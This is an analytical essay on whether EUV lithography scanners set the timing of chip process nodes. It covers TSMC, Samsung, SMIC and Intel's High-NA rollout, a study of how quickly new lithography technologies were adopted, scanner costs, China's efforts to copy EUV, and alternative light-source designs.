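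Samsung went straight to EUV for its 7 nm node. It announced the start of production in October 2018, and the first phones with the chips followed in August 2019. Apple had been selling phones with TSMC's 7 nm chips since September 2018. Samsung's node is the clearest case of a late scanner delaying a node, because its 7 nm process could not go into production until EUV was ready. Had the scanner been ready a year sooner, the node would probably have come out at least several months earlier. Samsung did not have to wait for EUV, though, since TSMC had shown that immersion lithography was good enough for 7 nm.

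Patton described the same choice from GlobalFoundries' side in February 2018. He said one competitor was going straight to EUV; he did not name it, but the description fits Samsung. His own customers wanted to finalise their designs that year, and he said, "I cannot put EUV in the critical path for my customers". The scanners were available about 75 percent of the time and needed to reach 85 percent. The pellicle also absorbed too much light. He planned to launch with immersion and add EUV later, starting with contacts and vias because these could be made without a pellicle.

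GlobalFoundries never sold a 7 nm chip. It stopped development in August 2018, although it had been installing EUV scanners since the previous autumn (Moore, *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the "Bleeding Edge"*). Patton later explained that the company had not planned to build much 7 nm capacity, which made the business hard to justify (McLellan, 2019, *GLOBALFOUNDRIES After the Pivot*). Cost therefore decided whether the company's 7 nm node would arrive at all. Cheaper patterning might have improved the case, but EUV scanners were a large expense for a company with small volumes.

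Samsung's head start in using EUV on a full node did not give it a lasting lead, as both Samsung and TSMC began producing 5 nm chips in 2020.

### SMIC's nodes without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, shows how far a company can get without EUV. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to export EUV scanners to China, so SMIC has had to rely on immersion. Analysts found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, and Huawei put a more advanced one in its Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. In late 2025 Huawei introduced a phone processor made on a newer SMIC process, which analysts described as 5 nm-class but found less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

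The lack of EUV does not explain why SMIC reached 7 nm later than TSMC, because TSMC's N7 did not use EUV either. SMIC was already about four years behind at 14 nm, which it began producing in volume in 2019. The Bitcoin chip went on sale in 2021, three years after N7, and the Huawei phone came five years after N7. SMIC was then working under American export controls that restricted much more than lithography. Its customers also had few alternatives, so it could sell chips at a cost and yield that might have kept a commercial rival from launching.

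EUV matters more at 5 nm. A conference report by the design-software company Cadence described TSMC's N5 as "not manufacturable by immersion". SMIC's newer process does not disprove this, because it is less dense than N5. It arrived five years after TSMC's with a smaller shrink, and getting an EUV scanner earlier would probably have helped with both. Any estimate of how much sooner the node would have arrived is a guess, because SMIC would still have had to learn to use the machine and overcome other restrictions.

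### What chipmakers gave up to keep their dates

Patton suggested that some companies accepted weaker nodes to stay on schedule because their customers sold phones. He said these companies were "very focused on the Christmas season" and had to bring out a new node even if it offered little improvement.

Patton's examples were 20 nm and 10 nm. He considered 20 nm a weak node because it gave little extra density or performance, and according to SemiWiki, he thought it was a mistake to add multi-patterning there without much scaling. TSMC's next node, 16 nm, introduced a new transistor but kept nearly the same wiring dimensions as 20 nm. Patton said chipmakers again added many masks for a modest shrink at 10 nm, so the cost of a transistor fell less than usual. GlobalFoundries skipped that node. TSMC's record of five nodes in ten years therefore overstates how quickly its chips became denser.

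The density gain of N7+, 15 to 20 percent, is a rough measure of what TSMC lost at 7 nm by not having EUV. If density doubles every two years, that gain is worth five or six months of progress. The loss was probably larger, because N7+ used EUV on only a few layers and TSMC had first designed 7 nm for immersion. N5 used EUV for up to 14 layers, according to TechPowerUp, and Cadence gives its logic density as 1.8 times that of N7. A new generation would have brought some of that increase without EUV, so the gain from EUV at 7 nm lies somewhere between the N7+ and N5 figures.

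Multi-patterning also reduced yield and raised costs on nodes that arrived on time. TSMC reported that N6, a later version of its 7 nm process that used more EUV, needed fewer masks than N7, which improved yield and shortened production. GlobalFoundries expected its immersion-based 7 nm process to cut the cost of a chip by 30 to 45 percent. The saving would have been larger without the layers that needed triple or quadruple patterning, according to AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Details 7 nm Plans*.

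By 5 nm, a further delay to EUV would have been much harder to work around. TSMC was preparing for trial production of N5 in April 2019, only about a year after the scanners were ready. If EUV had arrived two years later, TSMC could have postponed N5 or released a less dense process under the same name, using around 100 masks. It had already done the latter at 20 nm, and its phone customers would still have wanted new chips in 2020.

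## How long chipmakers wait once a new scanner is on sale

Chipmakers have adopted some new lithography technologies nearly as soon as the scanners worked, as would be expected if a missing scanner were all that held back a node. In other cases, they kept buying mostly older machines for a decade after a better one went on sale, and new nodes still arrived during that time.

### Ten new technologies from 1972 to 2009

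Adner and Kapoor tried to explain why the wait varies so much. They interviewed 32 experts, most with more than 20 years in the industry, and obtained sales figures and machine specifications from the market-research firm VLSI Research. For each new technology, they counted the years from its first commercial sale until it took a larger share of the year's market than the technology it was replacing. All ten technologies could print finer features than their predecessors from the day they went on sale, so resolution alone cannot explain why some caught on faster than others.

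Adner and Kapoor's explanation combines two factors. One is how much the masks and resists had to change before chipmakers could benefit from the new machine. They measured this by counting articles about mask and resist problems in the trade journal *Solid State Technology*, and rated a technology "high" if it had more than the average of 4.6 articles. Most technologies rated high had a shorter wavelength, which required new materials. Immersion rated low because it kept the 193 nm light and could reuse existing masks and resists with minor changes.

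The other factor is how much further engineers could improve the old technology. The researchers measured this by comparing the finest resolution the old technology offered in the year the new technology went on sale with the finest it reached afterwards.

| New technology | First sold | Change to masks and resists | Room to stretch the old technology | Years to overtake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
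| Proximity printing | 1972 | Low | Low | 2 |
| Projection | 1973 | Low | Low | 2 |
| G-line (436 nm) | 1978 | Low | Low | 5 |
| 193 nm immersion | 2005 | Low | Low | 4 |
| I-line (365 nm) | 1985 | Low | High | 7 |
| 248 nm | 1988 | High | High | 11 |
| 193 nm | 1996 | High | High | 11 |
| 157 nm | | High | High | Never |
| Electron beam | 1976 | High | Low | Never |
| X-ray | 1978 | High | Low | Never |

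When both factors were low, the new technology took just over three years on average. I-line needed little from masks and resists, but it had to compete with G-line machines, which Canon was fitting with larger lenses. Nikon began selling I-line machines in 1985, and G-line machines kept improving for another six years. I-line took the lead in 1991, so the counts in the table seem to include the year of first sale.

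If the old technology had little room to improve but the new one lacked masks and resists, Adner and Kapoor expected the old machines to keep selling until these were ready. Customers would then switch quickly. They never made that switch to electron beams or X-rays, and g-line replaced projection while both still had unsolved problems.

### How 248 nm scanners reached 130 nm

When 248 nm machines went on sale in 1988, existing resists could not absorb enough of the new light to react properly. Chemists had to develop chemically amplified resists, in which a little light sets off a much larger reaction. Adner and Kapoor tracked the problem by counting papers on 248 nm resists at SPIE's annual lithography conference. The count peaked in 1994, and sales of the machines took off as it fell. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask, which uses interference between light waves to sharpen the image, had improved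 I-line's resolution from 500 nm to 350 nm, so the 248 nm machines faced much stronger competition than in 1988.

A few years later, engineers were extending the established 248 nm technology. The industry's 1991 roadmap assumed that it would reach its limit of 250 nm by 1996, when 193 nm scanners would go on sale. The new scanners went on sale that year, but their resists were not ready. The 1997 roadmap moved the limit for 248 nm to 150 nm by 1999, and the 1999 roadmap moved it to 130 nm by 2001, a target that the 248 nm scanners met on time.

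The wavelength stayed the same, so all of this improvement came from a higher numerical aperture and a lower k1. Together they made features 48 percent smaller than the 1991 limit, nearly two nodes' worth of shrink at the traditional 30 percent per node. According to the 1991 roadmap, those nodes should have needed a new scanner.

Adner and Kapoor call this kind of extension a "last resort". Chipmakers and industry associations saw that 193 nm would be late and moved research money into 248 nm. This kept nodes on schedule, but it probably also delayed 193 nm further, because some of the money would otherwise have gone to it. Engineers on the failed 157 nm programme had to develop better calcium fluoride for their lenses, which also improved the older 193 nm lenses.

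The 193 nm scanners took eleven years to overtake the 248 nm ones, but chipmakers kept shrinking features in the meantime. Adner and Kapoor note that the industry kept pace with Moore's law despite repeated delays in lithography. Getting 193 nm resists a year sooner would have brought a node forward only if the 193 nm scanners had then reached the required feature size before improved 248 nm scanners did.

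### Weak points in the study

The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, even though there are only ten cases, all from one industry, and I-line is the only one with its combination of ratings. Seven of the technologies eventually overtook their predecessors. The four with both ratings low were the fastest, I-line came next, and the two with both ratings high were the slowest. Only one of the 105 ways to distribute those ratings among seven results produces that order. But this calculation assumes that the raters did not know the results, and Adner, Kapoor and their experts all did.

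Dividing everything into high and low also gives a technology slightly above the average number of articles the same rating as one far above it. The number of articles may partly reflect the delay itself, because a resist problem that lasts for years gives engineers more to write about. Adner and Kapoor counted articles published up to five years after the first sale and found the same pattern with ten years, but a longer period doesn't fix this problem.

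The rating for the old technology has a similar flaw, which I think is more serious for the question of node dates.

When a new technology catches on slowly, engineers have more years to improve the old one, which raises the old one's rating. They kept improving 248 nm lithography because 193 nm was late. Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that they measured how far engineers did extend each technology, not how far they could have. They reply that their experts agreed on the limits, but those experts were judging in hindsight.

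The starting date is also a problem. Adner and Kapoor count from the first sale, when a machine may print fine lines but be far too slow for a factory. Electron-beam machines, for example, could take ten hours to write one wafer. Low-NA EUV falls outside the study, but a count from its first sale would include the five years chipmakers spent waiting mainly for a stronger light source.

A new scanner also appears in a node long before it outsells the old technology. Only the finest layers of a chip need the newest scanner, so a chipmaker can depend on it while still buying the older kind in greater numbers. High-NA EUV is an extreme example. Intel was already selling chips made partly with it in July 2026, when only about ten of the machines were running worldwide. ASML planned to make around 65 Low-NA scanners that year alone.

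### High-NA EUV from first installation to first product

With high-NA scanners, outsiders can follow the wait as it happens. When Cutress visited Intel's factory in Hillsboro, Oregon, in April 2024, engineers had just finished installing the first commercial machine, an EXE:5000. Malik dates the machine's first exposed wafer to the third quarter of that year. Intel completed acceptance testing of the production model, the EXE:5200B, in December 2025, according to *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* (van Gerven, 2026). The first product followed seven months later.

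| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | ASML ships the first modules to Intel |
| April 2024 | Intel has finished installing the EXE:5000 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | The machine exposes its first wafer |
| July 2025 | ASML ships the first EXE:5200B |
| December 2025 | Intel completes acceptance testing of an EXE:5200B |
| July 2026 | Intel announces volume production of some Panther Lake processors, with High-NA on selected 18A layers |

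Intel therefore needed about 27 months to get from an installed machine to a product. In February 2026 ASML's chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, declared the High-NA scanners ready for volume production, but Reuters' *Exclusive-ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) reported that chipmakers would need another two to three years to integrate them. Intel had a product less than five months after the declaration, sooner than ASML had suggested. It made the start easier by choosing layers it had also qualified on Low-NA scanners, so it could fall back on those scanners if High-NA gave trouble.

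The machines were also not yet fully ready in July 2026, when they were available 84 percent of the time, up from about 80 percent in February. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) gives ASML's targets as 90 percent in the fourth quarter and 93 percent in the longer term. Chipmakers can evidently sell chips made on a scanner before it is reliable enough to depend on.

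In September 2026 Intel reported that it had processed more than one million wafers with High-NA. According to Amir (2026), in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, this is about three-quarters of all High-NA wafers to date. The total includes wafers used for machine certification, testing and research as well as for Panther Lake, so it cannot be used to work out how many chips Intel has sold.

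The worldwide total gives a rough idea of how heavily chipmakers were using the machines. It rose from 500,000 wafers in late February to 1.35 million by mid-July, or about 185,000 a month. Ten scanners exposing 135 wafers an hour for 80 percent of the time could process roughly 780,000 a month, so chipmakers were using about a quarter of that capacity. The real share was somewhat higher, because some of the machines were slower or arrived partway through the period, but a busy production line would use far more of its capacity.

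### Who plans to use it next

Memory makers expect to follow Intel. ASML (2026) announced in September that Samsung would introduce High-NA into volume DRAM production by 2028. SK hynix, which installed an EXE:5200B at its M16 factory in September 2025, is aiming for the same year, according to TrendForce.

Samsung is more cautious about logic chips. Chen (2026), in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus*, reports that it is weighing the cost of the equipment against the need to make its contract chipmaking profitable again. The debate is now more about financial returns than yield. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) says Samsung is targeting its 1 nm process, due around 2030.

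TSMC does not plan to use High-NA scanners for any node it has scheduled through 2029, including A14 in 2028 and A13 and A12 in 2029. In April 2026 it had "no current plans" to adopt them, according to The Edge Singapore. In September, TSMC (2026) announced that it would start using them in volume production in 2030 and expected to use them for more layers after that. It did not name the node, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* lists A10 or A11 as the likeliest.

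| Company | Where it plans to use High-NA | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Selected layers of 18A | July 2026 |
| Intel | 14A | 2027–2028 |
| Samsung | DRAM | By 2028 |
| SK hynix | DRAM | By 2028 |
| Samsung | 1 nm logic | About 2030 |
| TSMC | Node not named | 2030 |

The date for 14A comes from TrendForce. If TSMC keeps to its plan, it will put High-NA into production about four years after Intel does and six years after Intel installed the first machine.

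### The argument over price

A High-NA scanner costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as a Low-NA one. That increase is close to the historical pattern. Across 90 lithography machines, Adner and Kapoor found that price rose by about 1.2 percent for every 1 percent improvement in resolution. At that rate, going from 13 nm to 8 nm would raise the price by about 76 percent, to around $350 million. Chipmakers have paid for similar improvements before, but usually when the old machines could not be improved much further.

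TSMC doesn't think Low-NA has reached that point. In *TSMC skips high-NA for A14* (van Gerven, 2025), Kevin Zhang explains that the company can go from 2 nm to A14 with about the same number of processing steps, and that it tries to add as few masks as possible with each generation. TSMC also has unusually many Low-NA scanners. TrendForce cites an estimate that it owned 56 percent of the world's installed EUV machines in 2023.

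The price per machine matters less than the price per exposure, which also depends on the machine's speed and availability. The table below assumes that a High-NA scanner costs twice as much as a Low-NA one and that a mature Low-NA scanner is available 93 percent of the time. The speeds are ASML's current figures and forecasts.

| Situation | Low-NA wafers an hour | High-NA wafers an hour | High-NA availability | Scanner cost of one High-NA exposure (Low-NA = 1) |
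|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 220 | 135 | 84% | 3.6 |
| About 2030, if Low-NA did not improve | 220 | 180 | 93% | 2.4 |
| About 2030, with faster Low-NA | 330 | 180 | 93% | 3.7 |
| With larger masks as well | 330 | 252 | 93% | 2.6 |

These ratios are rough because they cover only the scanner's purchase price, and a faster Low-NA scanner would probably cost more than today's. They also depend on the dose and on how chipmakers run the machines. ASML rated the EXE:5200B at 175 wafers an hour when it shipped the first one, but the machine reached 135 in acceptance tests. The ratios still show why waiting can make sense. The 1,000-watt source could make Low-NA exposures cheaper about as fast as High-NA improves, much as Canon's larger lenses kept G-line competitive.

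Intel responds that one High-NA exposure can replace several, and Malik reports that it has found cases where one replaces three. At a cost ratio of 3.6, the High-NA exposure alone would still cost more than the three it replaces, so any saving has to come from the masks, etching and other steps that Intel no longer needs. Cutress cites SemiAnalysis modelling in which High-NA becomes cheaper for most layers around 2030, which is also the year TSMC has chosen for High-NA.

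The shortage of Low-NA scanners that ASML expects in 2027 and 2028 could bring the date forward. A chipmaker that can't buy enough of them may find High-NA worth its price, because each High-NA exposure frees the older machines for other work. Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel's contract chipmaking business, said in ASML's July announcement that qualifying High-NA had increased the output of Intel's existing machines.

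### Half-size fields, stitching and larger masks

A full field is 33 mm long in the direction that High-NA optics shrink eightfold, so its pattern would be 264 mm long on the mask. Standard masks are six inches (152 mm) across and have room for only half of it. The proposed 6-by-12-inch masks, at 305 mm long, could carry the whole pattern.

Until then, a chip larger than half a field needs stitching, and the two parts of any wire that crosses the seam have to connect. Intel says customers can manage with today's masks by arranging a design to fit the smaller field or by using Intel's stitching process and the design software that goes with it.

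The first products, laptop processors and memory chips, avoid most of the difficulty because they fit inside a half field. Intel, Samsung and SK hynix can therefore make them with High-NA without stitching. Stitching most affects the large AI processors that TSMC makes for its customers. The companies may be split partly because they make different chips. Intel's success with Panther Lake doesn't show that stitching works well on a chip twice the size of the High-NA field.

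TSMC and ASML plan a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and production by 2033. Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*, adds that qualification of production lines should begin by 2031. Samsung has joined the effort, and Intel says it has promoted the larger format for more than three years. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that the change could raise output on High-NA machines by 40 percent.

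Introducing larger masks will take years because a mask passes through so many other machines. In *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'*, the Korean journalists 박 and 황 (2026) list the mask materials, inspection equipment, factory automation and design software that suppliers will have to adapt. High-NA went on sale in 2023, but the larger masks, a complement in Adner and Kapoor's terms, will not be ready for another decade. TSMC plans to start using High-NA without them, so they can affect only how widely it uses the technology.

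### Whether the process has enough margin

Nenni thinks High-NA may never suit logic production in the form ASML first envisioned. Besides the shallow focus and thin resists, he cites the electrons that EUV light knocks loose in the resist, which travel a short distance and blur the pattern. Masks need new correction software because the optics stretch the image. Some mask defects are hard to find because they show up only under EUV light. The building also needs changes to its power, cooling and vibration control.

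After announcing the matching yields on Panther Lake, Intel said that its High-NA products perform at least as well as those made with Low-NA, and that alignment, speed and availability meet its expectations. ASML says focus and alignment are comparable on the two kinds of scanner. Both companies want High-NA to succeed, but Intel is selling the chips, so the process works for those layers.

High-NA will have less margin on finer features. By the resolution formula, it can print the finest wires on 18A with a k1 of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for Low-NA. At High-NA's advertised limit of 8 nm, its k1 falls to about 0.32. Nenni's objections concern features closer to that limit, where random gaps and blurred edges do more damage.

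### What the split between Intel and TSMC shows

High-NA is evidence that scanners do not set the dates of current nodes. Intel designed 18A to ship without it, and TSMC has scheduled four nodes without it. A14 was the first generation meant for High-NA on imec's roadmap, which Cutress reproduces, but TSMC still plans to begin making A14 in 2028. If ASML had finished the scanner a year sooner, the dates for 18A and A14 would probably be the same.

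TSMC may have given up some density to keep those dates. TSMC (2026) says A13 will take up 6 percent less area than A14 and go into production a year later. If density doubles every two years, a gain that size takes only about two months. But A13 is a deliberately small step that lets customers reuse their A14 designs, so most of the shortfall probably comes from that choice and not from the lack of a new scanner.

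Process learning explains part of Intel's behaviour. Its engineers needed 27 months with the machine to use it for one product, even with Low-NA as a fallback, and they started with 18A to prepare for 14A. A future node that requires High-NA would therefore need the scanner at least two years before launch. Process learning is a weaker explanation for TSMC's wait, because TSMC already has High-NA scanners for research and will have had years to learn by 2030. Unless its planned layers are much harder than Intel's, it could probably have started sooner.

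Cost is the explanation that best fits the wait at TSMC and Samsung's logic business. TSMC's executives have consistently given it as their reason, and the planned start in 2030 agrees with the SemiAnalysis estimate of when High-NA becomes worthwhile. But the high cost of High-NA has not delayed any of TSMC's nodes, because the company has chosen a cheaper way to make them. In the history of 248 nm, chipmakers also kept using the old scanner for longer, so the node did not have to wait for the new scanner.

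Intel and TSMC also face different risks. Intel lost years at 10 nm after relying on immersion for too long, and it has more to gain from a technology that its larger rival lacks. TSMC is already ahead and has customers who would suffer if an unfamiliar scanner caused a delay. Adopting High-NA early could therefore be sensible for Intel, and waiting sensible for TSMC, even if they agreed about how well it works.

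Intel's 14A and TSMC's A14 should provide a more direct comparison, since both are due around 2028 and only Intel's plan includes High-NA. If A14 arrives on time with similar density and cost, High-NA will not have been necessary for that generation. If 14A arrives clearly sooner or is much denser, the view that scanners set the timing of new nodes will look stronger. This comparison could still prove impossible, because ASML's July announcement left Intel free to decide whether to use High-NA in future nodes based on its customers' needs.

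## Whether money, copying or a different design shortens development

EUV took 21 years to go from the founding of EUV LLC, an American consortium, in 1997 to volume production in 2018. Its developers had to solve new problems, but they also faced years of doubt and small budgets and tried approaches that failed. A developer with more money, or with a finished machine to copy, could avoid some of these delays.

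### Immersion changed one part of a working machine

Burn Lin of TSMC made the case for 193 nm immersion in 2002, when the industry still planned to move to 157 nm light. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for 193 nm light, which shortens the wavelength in the water to about 134 nm. Immersion could therefore print finer detail than a 157 nm scanner without a new laser. ASML had a prototype by the end of 2003 and shipped a model for volume production in 2007. TSMC was making 40 nm chips with immersion in 2008.

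Immersion lithography took about six years to go from serious proposal to production. The laser, masks and stages already worked, and the physics was old, since microscopists had been putting liquid between lens and specimen since the nineteenth century. Engineers still had to keep a film of water under the lens while the wafer moved quickly beneath it, without leaving bubbles or drops that would spoil the pattern.

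Immersion was quick to develop because engineers added water to a scanner that ASML had already been improving for over a decade. The count is longer if it includes that earlier work. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts 27 years between ASML's first 248 nm scanner, in 1991, and TSMC's 7 nm production on immersion scanners.

### What doubt and small budgets cost EUV

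VerWey reports that in 1997 a task force convened by SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, ranked EUV fourth among the likely successors to optical lithography, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. EUV LLC's early budget was around $60 million a year. As late as 2005, several researchers said EUV was "headed for failure", and engineers had made it less urgent by extending DUV scanners.

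More money before 1997 might have saved several years of development, but it might not have brought a node forward by as much. In its mid-1990s roadmap, the industry did not expect to need a new kind of lithography until 2005, and DUV then lasted much longer than that. EUV still took more than five years after ASML had its customers' money in 2012, mainly because of the light source, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for those years.

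### Why Canon and Nikon left

Canon and Nikon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, so they did not lack skill, but they divided their effort. Canon invested heavily in X-ray lithography until 2001, and Nikon pursued electron beams alongside EUV until 2005. ASML also had an electron-beam venture, but closed it in early 2001.

The American government also held back Japanese scanner makers by refusing to let EUV LLC license its technology to them, while ASML joined the consortium in 1999. EUV LLC's former head later wrote that the refusal had prevented "a robust competitive environment". Japan set up its own programme with government support in 2002, and by 2003 observers were already describing it as catching up.

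Even so, Nikon announced in 2007 that it would ship its first two EUV machines to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. Canon had left EUV development by 2009 and Nikon left in 2011, as development costs climbed. Suppliers had quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV scanner in 2001, but the one Samsung received in 2010 cost $120 million. The AI Futures Project says ASML could keep going only because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it. But they invested in 2012, after Canon and Nikon had left, so the investment better explains why ASML survived than why its rivals left.

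The Japanese programme included three makers of light sources, Komatsu, Ushio and Gigaphoton, and none of them had a factory-ready source before ASML did. This suggests the source was hard to make and ASML's supplier was not unusually slow. Only companies with enough money could afford to wait until the source was ready.

### China's attempt to copy EUV

China has advantages that ASML lacked. Its engineers know that EUV works and which approaches failed. For example, they can skip liquid xenon, which ASML tried in the light source before settling on tin. China also has far more state money. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* cites an announced investment of $43 billion in Chinese EUV, about six times what ASML spent on its own research. CSIS warns that such funding often leads to duplicated projects and ventures that survive only through political backing.

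#### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team built a much larger one to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers did much of the work under false names, and some of the parts came from older ASML machines. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers.

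The prototype made EUV light but had still not produced a working chip in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. On those dates, the step would take China three to five years, compared with about two for ASML's prototypes, though a "working chip" may be a harder goal than the test chips of 2008.

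Optics are the weakest part. The recruits came from ASML, which buys its mirrors from Zeiss, so they probably know more about the light source and assembling the scanner than about polishing mirrors. Zeiss makes its EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML. Reuters' sources say that an institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but that the optics still need significant refinement.

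#### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, displayed an EUV light source that it says is 90 percent domestic. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory and was founded in 2024. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* gives the company's specifications as a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV and over 100 hours of continuous running. The specifications omit where Langdao measured the 15 watts.

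If the 15 watts reached the scanner, the calculation used earlier for ASML's sources would give about 12 wafers an hour. If Langdao measured the 15 watts at the plasma, and Langdao's source loses the same share of light on the way to the scanner as ASML's sources did, perhaps 4 watts would arrive, enough for about three wafers an hour.

Staff at the exhibition said mass production of the source was three to five years away. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Both were also slow to improve at ASML. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that a Korean maker of sources for inspection equipment could also claim to have made EUV light and printed a pattern. Such a claim would be true but would mean little for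 commercial chip production.

#### When a Chinese EUV scanner might be ready

Analysts at the bank UBS think China is unlikely to develop EUV scanners within a decade. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the analysts compare China's abilities with ASML's in about 2004. The AI Futures Project matches the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's machines of 2008 or 2006 and adds the 12 or 14 years that ASML then needed to reach 5 nm production, which gives 2037 to 2039 for China. Counting from the start of each country's EUV effort instead gives 2038 to 2044.

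| Forecast or target | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao's exhibition staff | Mass production of the light source | 2029–2031 |
| UBS | A Chinese EUV scanner | Probably after 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale production at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |

These dates could all be right, because they refer to different events. The AI Futures Project assumes that China moves at ASML's speed, so its figures are a baseline for judging whether copying helps, not evidence that it doesn't. If Chinese chipmakers were using large numbers of domestic EUV scanners at 5 nm by 2032, money and copying would have saved at least five years.

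#### What Chinese immersion scanners suggest

China has had longer to copy immersion lithography. SMEE, its first large scanner maker, was founded in 2002, and between 2021 and 2024 alone Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines that engineers could take apart. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that series production of Chinese immersion tools began only in 2026, led by the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna.

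China planned to build about five of these scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expected to ship 130 immersion systems in 2026. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) adds that the Chinese machines are slower to qualify, less reliable and still partly dependent on Japanese components. It presents the news as refuting the AI Futures Project's forecast of commercial-scale Chinese immersion in the mid-2030s. But that forecast was about large-scale production at 7 nm, so a few first deliveries don't show whether it was wrong.

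It is somewhat unfair to compare the 24 years SMEE has spent copying the machine with the six its original maker took to develop it, because SMEE had to build the whole scanner rather than add water to an existing one. Chinese chipmakers could also buy better machines from ASML, so they had little reason to test a domestic one. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run such a machine in its factory. Export controls have since given chipmakers a reason to try, so progress may be faster from here.

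A scanner maker needs those customers because many faults appear only when a factory runs real wafers. Engineers then have to work out whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer. Former employees and stolen documents can help them do this, but someone still has to run wafers to reveal the faults.

### Designs that would avoid some of the steps

Several groups would rather replace a difficult part of EUV than copy it.

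#### Free-electron lasers

A free-electron laser makes light without tin. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swerve from side to side and give off light with a wavelength of roughly

wavelength = magnet period / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here γ is the electron's total energy divided by its rest energy, 0.511 million electronvolts (MeV), and K measures how strongly the magnets bend the electron's path. With a magnet period of 3 cm and a K of 1, electrons need an energy of about 660 MeV to emit 13.5 nm light.

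The laser turns only about 1 percent of the beam's energy into light. *The Development of Energy-Recovery Linacs* (Adolphsen, Andre and colleagues, 2022) describes how to recover most of the rest. The accelerator sends the used beam through its cavities a second time, half a cycle out of step, so the electrons slow down and return their energy to the cavities. Jefferson Lab in Virginia ran a beam of more than 1.1 megawatts this way with only about 300 kilowatts of installed radio-frequency power. However, its electrons reached at most 150 MeV, and its laser produced infrared light.

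Ten scanners at 1,000 watts each would need 10 kilowatts of EUV. At 1 percent efficiency, that takes a 1-megawatt beam. If the laser were a tenth as efficient at this shorter wavelength, it would take a 10-megawatt beam. Adolphsen and colleagues thought the field needed a demonstration machine of that size before it built larger ones.

The American start-up xLight plans to pipe light from such a laser to ASML scanners in a factory, and says it aims to expose its first wafers by 2028. The laser would avoid the droplets, the debris and the collector mirror. But xLight would still have to show that it can sustain high power for months, and a fault in a shared source could stop every scanner connected to it. ASML will also keep improving its own source. A group at Tsinghua University is working on a different accelerator, a ring in which tightly packed groups of electrons radiate in step, and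 has reportedly received funding for a test site.

If one of these sources had been ready in 2012, EUV could have arrived several years earlier. Today the tin source is powerful enough for production, so a better source would mainly make scanners faster.

#### X-rays

In the original form of X-ray lithography, the mask sits just above the wafer and casts a shadow on it. No optics shrink the image, so the mask must carry the pattern at its final size. IBM and NTT gave up on the method because they could not solve the problems of making such masks.

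Substrate, another American start-up, is building a new X-ray system around a particle accelerator. In October 2025 it published images of features about 12 nm wide and said it wanted to be making chips by 2028. It has disclosed little about how the machine works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the design avoids the old mask problem. EUV had also printed lines in the laboratory by the 1980s and 1990s, although Substrate's are much finer.

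#### Nanoimprint

Canon's alternative machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and peels the template away. Because it doesn't project the pattern, it needs no EUV source or mirrors. But the template touches every wafer, so a stray particle can damage it and cause the same defect to repeat many times. The template also has to carry the pattern at the size it will have on the wafer, and the machine has to line it up with the layers below.

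Canon began this research in 2004 and put a machine for advanced chips on sale in 2023, claiming lines as narrow as 14 nm. It delivered one to a research consortium in Texas the following year. Dai Nippon Printing, which makes templates, says it aims to mass-produce finer 10 nm templates in 2027. Even with much simpler optics, Canon took 19 years to put a machine on sale, and chipmakers that buy one must still get it ready for volume production.

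#### Fewer mirrors

Tsumoru Shintake, a physicist in Okinawa, proposed a scanner with two mirrors in the illuminator and two in the projection optics, instead of the current four and six. If each mirror reflects 65 percent of the light, about 18 percent gets through, compared with 1.3 percent with ten mirrors. A 15-watt source would expose wafers about as fast as a 200-watt source does today, so this design could in principle have removed EUV's longest delay. However, raising the numerical aperture (NA) may undo the gain. Es'kin and colleagues point to a later four-mirror design in which the light strikes the mirrors eight times for an NA of 0.5 and twelve times for 0.7. After twelve reflections, less than a tenth as much light remains as after six.

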